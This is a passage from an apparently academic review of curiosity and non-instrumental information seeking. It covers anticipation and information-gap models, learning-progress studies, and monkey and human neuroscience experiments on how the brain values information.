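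In their model, someone who knows that a reward $R$ will arrive after a delay $T$ enjoys anticipation of $R\,e^{-\nu(T-t)}$ at time $t$, which grows as the reward approaches. The rate $\nu$ sets how quickly it grows. Later enjoyment counts for less, at a discount rate $\gamma$. Adding up the anticipation over the whole wait gives

$$V_{\text{ant}} = R\,\frac{e^{-\gamma T}-e^{-\nu T}}{\nu-\gamma}$$

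and the total value of knowing that the reward will come is

$$Q = (\eta_0 + c\,|\delta|)\,V_{\text{ant}} + R\,e^{-\gamma T}$$

The constant $\eta_0$ is the ordinary weight of anticipation, $\delta$ is the reward prediction error when the news arrives, and $c$ sets how much surprise intensifies the feeling.

The surprise term is needed to explain why people want the news. Suppose that looking forward to a guaranteed prize is worth 4 to someone. With a 50% chance of the prize and no news, the wait is worth 2. With news, it is worth 4 half the time and 0 the other half, which still averages 2, so the person has no reason to ask. If the surprise of good news raises the 4 to 6, the average rises to 3 and the person wants to know.

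The model also explains why pigeons in several experiments have chosen an option that gives food half the time over one that always does, when a signal reveals the result early and the wait for the food is long enough. The table shows the formulas' results with the values that Iigaya and colleagues used ($R = 1$, $\nu = 0.5$, $\eta_0 = 3$ and $c = 3$, in units where $\gamma = 1$).

| Delay before the reward | Value of a certain reward | Value of a 50% chance with early news |
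|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **1.18** | 0.69 |
| 1.4 | 1.75 | **3.49** |
| 8 | **0.11** | 0.06 |

A certain reward brings no surprise and therefore no extra pleasure. If the delay is short, there is hardly any time to savour the good news, and if it is very long, discounting removes most of its value. Experiments had not clearly confirmed the prediction that people return to preferring the certain reward at long delays.

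### Gaps in knowledge

In 1994 George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity arises when people notice a gap in what they know and feel driven to fill it. *The Curious U* (2025) traces this way of thinking to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who described curiosity as a product of two quantities:

$$C \propto \bar E \times H$$

Modelling curiosity as $\bar E \times H$, where $\bar E$ is the average strength of the answers that come to mind and $H$ is the entropy over them, helps to explain why people are often most curious about things they partly know. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has many possible answers but only weak ones, so the product might be 0.1 × 2 bits = 0.2 bits. For someone torn between two plausible answers, it might be 0.6 × 1 bit = 0.6 bits. An expert has a strong answer but almost no uncertainty, so the product might be 0.9 × 0.1 bits = 0.09 bits.

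Russell Golman and Loewenstein later developed the information gap into a theory of when people want to know and when they would rather not. Leaving out the payoff itself, the value of a state of mind is

$$U = \sum_i w_i\,(\bar v_i - H_i)$$

For each question $i$ on a person's mind, $\bar v_i$ is how pleasant the possible answers are on average, $H_i$ is the entropy of the person's beliefs about the answer, and $w_i$ is the attention the person gives the question. An open question is unpleasant in proportion to the attention it gets. Finding the answer reduces the entropy to zero, but a surprising answer can also increase attention to the question.

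Suppose a medical test is equally likely to show good health, with a pleasantness of 0, or a disease, with a pleasantness of −4. Someone who thinks about it constantly ($w = 1$) has a value of −2 − 0.69 = −2.69 without the result and −2 on average with it, and so wants to know. Someone who has mostly put it out of mind ($w = 0.2$) has a value of −0.54 without the result. If getting the result would raise $w$ to 1, the average value would fall to −2, so this person would rather not know.

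### Three motives at once

Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2020 that people ask three things about a piece of information: whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will help them understand the world. In the simplest form of the account, the value of the information is a weighted sum

$$\text{value} = w_1\,U_{\text{action}} + w_2\,U_{\text{feeling}} + w_3\,U_{\text{understanding}}$$

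in which each term can be negative. A person avoids information when the total falls below zero. The test result might help with treatment but cause misery, and the decision depends on the weights.

The account covers almost every case the others cover, but this breadth is also a weakness. With three adjustable weights per person, it can fit nearly any pattern of choices unless researchers separately measure how useful, pleasant and relevant each piece of information is.

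### Good news and bad news

The accounts differ most clearly about bad news.

| Account | When the news is probably good | When the news is probably bad |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of uncertainty | Wants to know | Wants to know just as much |
| Boosted anticipation | Wants to know, more so before a longer wait | Avoids the news if dread outweighs savouring |
| Information gap | Wants to know | Avoids the news if it would draw attention to something unpleasant |
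| Three motives | Wants to know | Depends on the weights and on whether the news is useful |

The chance of winning is less helpful for telling them apart. Entropy is highest at 50%, and so is the average boost from surprise in a simple version of the anticipation model, because likely news causes little surprise and surprising news is rare.

People often want to know even when the news may be bad. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* (2021) reviews experiments in which people were more curious about a lottery the more uncertain its result was, for losses as well as gains. This supports the uncertainty account, but *Curiosity or savouring?* (2021) found that information seeking is, as its subtitle puts it, "modulated by both uncertainty and valence", where valence means how good or bad the news may be.

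Experiments have also tested the two motives against each other. Suppose you will receive two random prizes, one between 280 and 320 points and the other between 150 and 270, and can see only one in advance. Seeing the second removes more of your uncertainty about the total. Yet most people lean towards seeing the first, which has the higher average, and many weigh both considerations. With losses, people tend to look at the smaller expected loss, though this tendency is weaker. Savouring and dread can explain both preferences, but a dislike of uncertainty about the total cannot explain either on its own.

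In *The value of what's to come* (Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues, 2020), 39 people chose between "Find out now" and "Keep it secret" before waiting 1 to 40 seconds for a picture they might enjoy. They chose to find out more often when the wait was longer. The chance of a reward, which ranged from 5% to 95%, did not significantly affect their choices on average, although individuals differed.

In Bennett and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, people were slightly less interested in the informative cards when the cards turned over more slowly and the wait grew from 6 seconds to 30. The two findings are compatible, because slower cards also delay the news, whereas in Iigaya and colleagues' task the news always came at once and only the time left to enjoy it changed. A penalty for every second of uncertainty does not explain the card result well. Slow uninformative cards prolong uncertainty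 the most, so slowing the cards should have made the informative ones more attractive. Iigaya and colleagues' result, however, fits such a penalty as well as it fits savouring. Brain recordings have not settled the question, and *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* reports results that fit both explanations.

The strongest evidence against a simple appetite for information is that people sometimes avoid it. Investors look up their portfolios less often when markets are flat or falling than when they are rising, even though a falling market is when the information might matter. Neither Howard's value of information nor a dislike of uncertainty predicts this. The anticipation model can predict it, because a person who assigns a large negative value to the bad outcome will prefer not to find out. The information-gap theory and the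 three-motive account can predict it too. Current evidence therefore favours theories that include at least uncertainty and how the news will feel, but it does not single out one of them.

### A useful habit in the wrong place?

People in these experiments may be acting out of habit rather than a taste for information. Outside the laboratory, news is nearly always useful sooner or later, so people may have learned to collect it whenever they can, and they carry on when an experimenter makes it useless. *Metacognition of curiosity* mentions a version of this idea, in which people acquire the desire for information through evolution or experience because information generally helps them learn. Bennett and colleagues similarly suggest that the exact value of information is often too hard to calculate in natural surroundings, and that a general liking for it works like an exploration bonus.

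Several results fit the habit explanation well. People want useless news more when the stakes are higher, which is when news usually matters more. They also want it more before a long wait, which would normally leave more time to act on it. In the Horizon Task, people followed the same kind of rule of thumb, exploring more in long games even when exploring could not help them.

Other results fit the habit explanation less well. If people sought information only out of habit, they should stop once they see that it never helps. In Bennett and colleagues' first experiment, people's preference for information stayed the same over seven blocks and 112 rounds, although it reduced their winnings. This is only moderate evidence against the habit explanation, because an hour may be too short to undo a lifelong habit. The stronger evidence is that people tend to prefer good news and avoid bad news.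 A habit of collecting useful information would not produce this tendency, because news of a threat is at least as useful as news of a reward.

Part of the disagreement is about how the desire to know arose. A liking for sweet food probably evolved because sugar was a good source of energy, and people still enjoy sweetness when they are not hungry. The desire to know could likewise have arisen because information was useful and now operate even when it is not. The experiments can only establish how people choose today, and they choose as if some information were worth having even when they know they cannot use it. *Metacognition of curiosity* reports that people underestimate how strongly useless information attracts them, which suggests that they do not seek it as a deliberate policy.

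### Choosing what to learn

People spend hours on puzzles, languages and games that nobody pays them to learn. Researchers have asked what guides their choice among such activities. Two simple candidates are competence, or how well someone is currently doing, and novelty. A third is learning progress, the rate at which someone is improving.

In 2021, Alexandr Ten and colleagues tested whether competence or learning progress better explains which activities people choose. Participants moved freely between four learning activities of different difficulty, one of which was impossible to learn. Competence and progress can differ in such a task. Someone who has stayed at 60% correct and someone who has just risen from 40% to 60% are equally competent, but only the second is making progress. Someone who has mastered an easy activity is more competent than someone guessing at an impossible one,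 but neither is making progress. Participants used their competence to steer away from easy activities, and models that included both competence and learning progress described their choices best.

Novelty wears off with every encounter, whether or not a person learns anything, so it needs its own test. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) let people explore unfamiliar environments, some more predictable than others. A very noisy environment can be new but offer little to learn. People's exploration depended on both learning progress and novelty.

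*Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) examines how people judge their progress. Someone trying every combination of a lock makes progress with each failure, because it rules out a possibility, but the results alone show no improvement. The paper calls this hidden improvement latent learning progress. Its 175 participants played alchemists who could try to make any of six potions over 144 rounds. Each potion needed two or four ingredients in the right order, and a flask showed only whether the attempt had worked. Participants earned no payment for successful potions.

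The researchers calculated what remained to be discovered about each potion as

$$L = 1 - \frac{\text{different sequences tried}}{\text{possible sequences}}$$

and set it to 0 once the participant had made the potion. There are 12 possible sequences for a two-ingredient potion and 24 for a four-ingredient one. Five models then competed to explain which potion people chose next. All of them included past success with each potion.

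| What the model adds to past success | Estimated share of participants |
|---|---|
| Latent progress | 63% |
| Latent progress and links between recipes | 22% |
| Ordinary learning progress | 12% |
| Links between recipes | 4% |
| Nothing | 0% |

The fitted weights show that people tended to choose potions they had not yet mastered but were close to solving. Many worked on one potion until they found its recipe, then moved to another. The latent-progress model could therefore perform well only because people repeat their choices, but adding a term for repetition did not change which model performed best.

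The measure is closer to how far a person is from the solution than to how fast they are improving. Each new attempt rules out 1/12 of the possibilities for a two-ingredient potion but only 1/24 for a four-ingredient one, so someone seeking the fastest progress would start with the short recipes. Under the model, people instead favour the unsolved potion with the smallest share of sequences left. The study separates latent progress from past success but not from expected success, so competence could still partly explain their choices. Someone who has tried 18 of 24 sequences without repeating any has a 1 in 6 chance of succeeding on the next attempt, compared with 1 in 9 after 3 of 12. People might be drawn to the first potion because they expect to succeed soon, and not because of what they have learned about it.

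Participants' behaviour varied widely. One group of 75 learned most of the recipes and made 86% of the potions correctly in a final test. Another group of eight kept returning to a few potions they could already make. They succeeded 67% of the time when they could choose, but only 46% of the time in the test, which required every potion. A preference for success can keep people repeating what they already do well, instead of taking on the new challenges that a preference for progress encourages. All the participants were undergraduates, so the proportions may differ in other populations.

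## How the brain values information

If gaining information is itself rewarding, the brain should respond to it in some of the same ways as it responds to food, water or money. Neuroscientists have tested this by recording from single neurons in monkeys, scanning people's brains and giving people a drug that raises dopamine levels.

### A teaching signal

Most of this work concerns neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Their activity closely resembles the reward prediction error in reinforcement learning. They fire a burst when a reward, or a signal that predicts one, is better than expected, hardly respond when it is as good as expected, and briefly go quiet when it is worse. Many neuroscientists think these bursts and pauses adjust the connections between other neurons, so that the animal repeats actions that turned out better than expected. If the prospect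 of information also caused a burst, the same process would teach an animal to seek information even when it brings no extra food or water.

*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* points out that researchers who know the reward and measure the dopamine response can work out what the animal had predicted. Similarly, if two options lead to the same amount of water but dopamine neurons respond more to one of them, the neurons must be responding to something other than the water.

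### Monkeys that chose to know early

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) had each of two monkeys choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A little over two seconds later, the monkey received a large or a tiny drink of water, with equal probability. One colour led to a cue whose shape showed how big the drink would be, and the other led to a randomly chosen shape. The choice did not affect the amount of water, but one monkey picked the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always did.

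Advance notice might make a drink more enjoyable by giving the monkey time to prepare its mouth, so in a second version an informative cue appeared 1.5 seconds before the water in every round. The monkey's choice affected only whether it found out even earlier. Both monkeys still preferred to know sooner. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices.

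One of the monkeys received either 0.88 or 0.04 millilitres of water, an average of 0.46. The table shows the prediction errors, in millilitres, that would result if only water mattered.

| Moment | Informative colour | Random colour |
|---|---|---|
| The target appears | 0 | 0 |
| The cue appears | +0.42 or −0.42 | 0 |
| The water arrives | 0 | +0.42 or −0.42 |

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 neurons that they identified as dopamine neurons from their firing patterns. When the cue appeared and when the water was delivered, the neurons responded roughly as the table predicts. But they also responded more to the informative target than to the random one, which the water alone does not explain. If we pick one trial with each target at random, a typical neuron fired more for the informative target about 61% of the time.

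The neural difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference. In the other monkey, it was larger on days when the preference was stronger (correlation 0.44), while the response to water did not vary with the preference. The researchers selected neurons that responded to water, so the results do not show how common such responses are among dopamine neurons.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that the response helps animals learn. An informative cue allows a prediction error to occur as soon as the cue appears, whereas without one the error has to wait until the reward. On this view, the brain rewards itself for gaining information because its learning system needs it.

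### Neurons that wait for the news

White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2019), in *A neural network for information seeking*, studied brain activity between the first sign that information is coming and its arrival. They recorded from monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, and from parts of the striatum and pallidum, which belong to a group of deeper structures called the basal ganglia. Each monkey saw a picture that signalled a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of juice three seconds later. With some pictures, a cue revealed the result after one second. With others, the cue was meaningless, and the monkey found out only when the juice did or did not arrive.

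Of 154 neurons that responded to uncertainty about the juice, 65 changed their activity before the informative cue. When the cue had been uninformative, many of the same neurons changed their activity before the juice was due. Their activity was stronger for a 50% chance of juice than for guaranteed juice, so it did not simply reflect expected reward. It also grew stronger before the monkey looked towards the picture associated with the uncertain result.

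To test whether these areas drive information seeking, White and colleagues injected a drug that temporarily silences neurons into the striatum or pallidum on one side of the brain. Monkeys were normally quicker to look at a picture that would give them information than at one that would not. After an injection, this difference shrank for pictures on the side opposite the injection (17 sessions, p = 0.0009). It did not change in 26 control sessions. Silencing the striatum made monkeys slower to look at informative pictures, while silencing the pallidum made them quicker to look at uninformative ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the experiment measured how quickly monkeys looked at pictures, not what they would give up for information.

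### One value for juice and news

The lateral habenula, a small and evolutionarily ancient brain structure, influences dopamine neurons and tends to respond in the opposite direction. Earlier recordings had found habenula neurons that fired more when a monkey got less juice than predicted and also when it got less information. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such neurons combine juice and information into a single value that guides choices.

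In one study, 565 people and four monkeys did similar tasks. Each offer showed four possible rewards, and its colour or texture showed whether choosing it would reveal the result early. People chose the informative offer 69% of the time and would give up about 1 cent for the information, or 17% of an average offer's expected reward. One monkey gave up a similar share, 16%, in juice. People would pay 1.06 cents for the information when the reward was uncertain and still pay 0.72 cents when it was already certain, so about two thirds of the price was for something other than removing uncertainty, perhaps the reassurance of seeing the result confirmed.

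The task also tested which kind of uncertainty people and monkeys care about. Consider two offers with the same average:

| Four equally likely rewards | Entropy | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 1 bit | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0, 5, 5, 10 | 1.5 bits | 10 | 3.5 |

People and monkeys valued information more when the possible rewards had a higher standard deviation, which reflects how much is at stake. Their preferences did not follow entropy. This counts against models in which people pay to reduce entropy, such as the one Bennett and colleagues fitted to choices between sets of cards. An experiment cannot distinguish the two measures if it uses only lotteries with two possible prizes of fixed size.

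Bromberg-Martin and colleagues recorded 375 habenula neurons and 294 pallidum neurons in two of the monkeys. Many habenula neurons tracked an offer's total value, including juice and information, while pallidum neurons more often tracked only some of the offer's features. When a habenula neuron responded to an offer as if the offer were worse than usual, the monkey was less likely to choose it.

The researchers then stimulated the habenula with a weak electric current while a monkey considered an offer. Stimulation during the second offer made both monkeys less likely to choose it. The effect was equivalent to removing 0.164 millilitres of juice from the offer for one monkey and 0.036 millilitres for the other. Stimulation during the first offer had no significant effect. The experiment shows that the habenula can influence a decision as the animal makes it. It does not isolate the role of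 information, because the current lowered the value of the whole offer. The current may also have activated nerve fibres that only pass through the area.

Other areas seem to encode the value of information and the value of juice separately. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues note that most neurons did so in an earlier study of part of the prefrontal cortex.

### Scans of people deciding what to know

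Caroline Charpentier, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Tali Sharot scanned the brains of 36 people, according to ScienceDaily's *How your brain decides between knowledge and ignorance* (2019). The scans measured changes in blood oxygen across small volumes of tissue, each containing many neurons. Reward areas responded to the chance to learn about good outcomes as if it were valuable, but not to the chance to learn about bad ones. The orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, responded to the chance to get information, whether the news was likely to be good or bad.

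Kobayashi and Hsu (2019), in *Common neural code for reward and information value*, studied information that people could use. Their 37 participants saw a lottery with one possible gain and one possible loss, equally likely at first, and could buy information about the true probabilities before deciding whether to play. Suppose the lottery offers a gain of $9 or a loss of $6, and the information will show which result has a probability of 5/6. Without it, playing is worth $1.50 on average. If the gain is more likely, playing is worth $6.50. If the loss is more likely, playing is worth −$3.50, so the person declines and gets nothing. The average with the information is $3.25, so the information is worth $1.75. With a gain of $9 and a loss of $1, the same information is worth nothing, because the person should play in either case.

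Participants bought information more often when its calculated value was higher (a rank correlation of 0.62). Adding the pleasure of anticipation to the calculation raised the correlation to 0.87. Adding a fixed bonus for information, or one proportional to the reduction in entropy, did not improve the model.

To look for a shared code for the two values, Kobayashi and Hsu trained a program to estimate the lottery's value from patterns of activity in the striatum. The program could then estimate the value of the information from the same area. Training on the information's value and then estimating the lottery's value also worked, both in the striatum and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in judging what things are worth. Valuable lotteries tended to come with valuable information (a correlation of 0.62), but the program still succeeded after the researchers controlled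 for this.

Kobayashi and Hsu acknowledge that separate groups of neurons within the same small volume of tissue could produce this result. *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information* reports a similar division on a larger scale. In scans of 20 people, the anterior cingulate tracked information and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked reward, once the analysis removed what the two had in common. The signals seemed to combine in the striatum. When the journal rejected an earlier version, one of the reviewers' main concerns was that the experiment did not separate how useful information is from how much people value it for its own sake.

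*Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* also found that the anterior cingulate tracked how much people valued information, both before the information arrived and at the end of the round. But the regions the study focused on showed no significant response when information came early. A simple theory that treats early information as a reward would predict such a response.

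### What a dopamine drug changes

If dopamine makes information rewarding, raising dopamine levels might make people seek more information. In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking* (2020), Vellani, de Vries and colleagues gave 116 people L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, and 116 others a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received L-DOPA. Participants invested in a simulated stock market, saw whether the market rose or fell, and could bid up to 99 pence to see the value of their own shares or to avoid seeing it. They could not act on the information.

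| | Placebo | L-DOPA |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which people paid to know, out of 200 | 71.2 | 72.9 |
| Rounds in which people paid not to know | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Extra amount bid for news when the market rose rather than fell | 1.85p | 0.35p |

The drug reduced people's preference for good news, mainly because they became more willing to pay for news of large losses. The evidence for this effect is modest (p = 0.032). The drug did not make people seek more information overall, and Vellani and colleagues found no effect on mood or on what people expected their shares to be worth.

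A drug that raises dopamine levels throughout the brain may not strengthen the brief bursts that signal prediction errors, so the lack of an overall effect does not rule out a role for these bursts. The review *Active information sampling in health and disease* concludes that drugs acting on dopamine have generally not changed how much information people gather. It treats the L-DOPA result as an exception that concerns pleasant and unpleasant news.

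### A model that weighs information against effort

Looking for information takes effort and time that an animal could spend eating. *A Reinforcement Meta-Learning Framework of Executive Function and Information Demand* presents a computer model of how the brain might decide when looking is worthwhile. The model uses meta-learning, which here means that it adjusts its own settings as circumstances change, as well as learning which action is best. It connects the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, with maps of the visual field and with dopamine and related chemical messengers. It learns where to look by weighing the value of information against the effort of getting it, much as the best planner in the web of cash compares the value of a click with its fee.

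The model reproduces findings on both useful and useless information. In the model, dopamine carries a measure of value that approximates free energy, the quantity that agents minimise in active inference. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* compares the same model with two rival theories of that region, one that the region monitors performance and one that it decides how much mental control to exert. Neither rival can explain the combined results of the three experiments used in the comparison. The model shows that one mechanism could produce both kinds of information seeking, but a match to existing data does not show that the brain uses it.

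### Is a response in a reward area a reward?

The simplest explanation for why the same brain area responds to both information and money is that the information is useful. Even an ideal planner with no liking for knowledge would have to weigh useful information against money, so the shared code that Kobayashi and Hsu found does not show that information is a reward in itself. The monkey experiments are a better test of that idea because the animals could not use what they learned. Still, monkeys, like people, might value news out of habit.

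Neural activity can also reflect salience, meaning how strongly something attracts attention. *Dopamine in motivational control* (Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2010) describes dopamine neurons that respond to unpleasant or alerting events as well as to rewards. Salience explains the 2009 recordings poorly, because the neurons in that study distinguished good news from bad, and a neuron that signalled only salience would not be expected to do so.

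Another possibility is that the monkeys valued the cues themselves, not the information. For example, seeing the cue for a large drink might be worth 10 to a monkey, the cue for a small drink 0, and a meaningless cue 3. The informative colour would then be worth 5 on average, more than the random colour, because the good cue is so attractive. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledged that their experiment could not exclude this. But an animal that gives large rewards so much weight should also like gambles, and the 2024 study found that liking for gambles and liking for information are separate. Most people avoided risk and most of the monkeys sought it, but both valued information more when the reward was more uncertain.

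Anticipation is harder to rule out. In Iigaya and colleagues' scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the pleasure of looking forward to a reward during the wait, and the dopamine areas of the midbrain responded to news that changed this pleasure. The researchers controlled for the reward's ordinary expected value, so their model explains a midbrain response to news without treating information as a reward. The scalp recordings in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* fit both accounts, because the same cards increase anticipation and bring more information than expected.

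The 2024 results partly test the anticipation model. In its simplest version, the extra value of early news is proportional to the average surprise multiplied by the average reward. For rewards of 0 or 10 this gives 5 × 5 = 25, and for rewards of 10 or 20 it gives 5 × 15 = 75, although the uncertainty is the same. In the experiment, the value of information rose consistently with uncertainty but much less consistently with the expected reward. This counts against the simplest version, but other versions might fit.

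### Where a planning pseudo-reward would show up

The studies that tested for pseudo-rewards in planning recorded clicks, not brain activity. Kobayashi and Hsu's experiment comes close to testing for them in the brain, because the value of the information it offered is also the average pseudo-reward that the information would bring. But participants received the information only after they left the scanner, so the scans could not capture a reward for improving their plans.

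*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes an artificial neural network trained to choose which calculations to do before acting. Its choices resembled people's choices of where to look, and its internal activity resembled recordings from the prefrontal cortex of primates. The network models how a brain could control its planning, but the study did not measure what rewards the brain.

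The definition of the pseudo-reward suggests which prediction errors to look for in a brain recording. Suppose the spider is about to go left at a fork where each route has a hidden value of −48, −24, 24 or 48, and a person always clicks once, on the left, before moving. The click raises the expected value of the plan by 18 on average. With practice, the person should come to expect 18, or 36 with a pseudo-reward of weight 1. The table shows the prediction errors in each case.

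| The click reveals | Without a pseudo-reward | With a pseudo-reward |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | +30 | +12 |
| 24 | +6 | −12 |
| −24 | −18 | −12 |
| −48 | −18 | +12 |

If the brain adds a pseudo-reward for useful information, discovering a large hidden loss should cause the same burst of dopamine activity as discovering a large gain, because it lets the person avoid a bad route. Without the pseudo-reward, discovering the loss should cause a dip.
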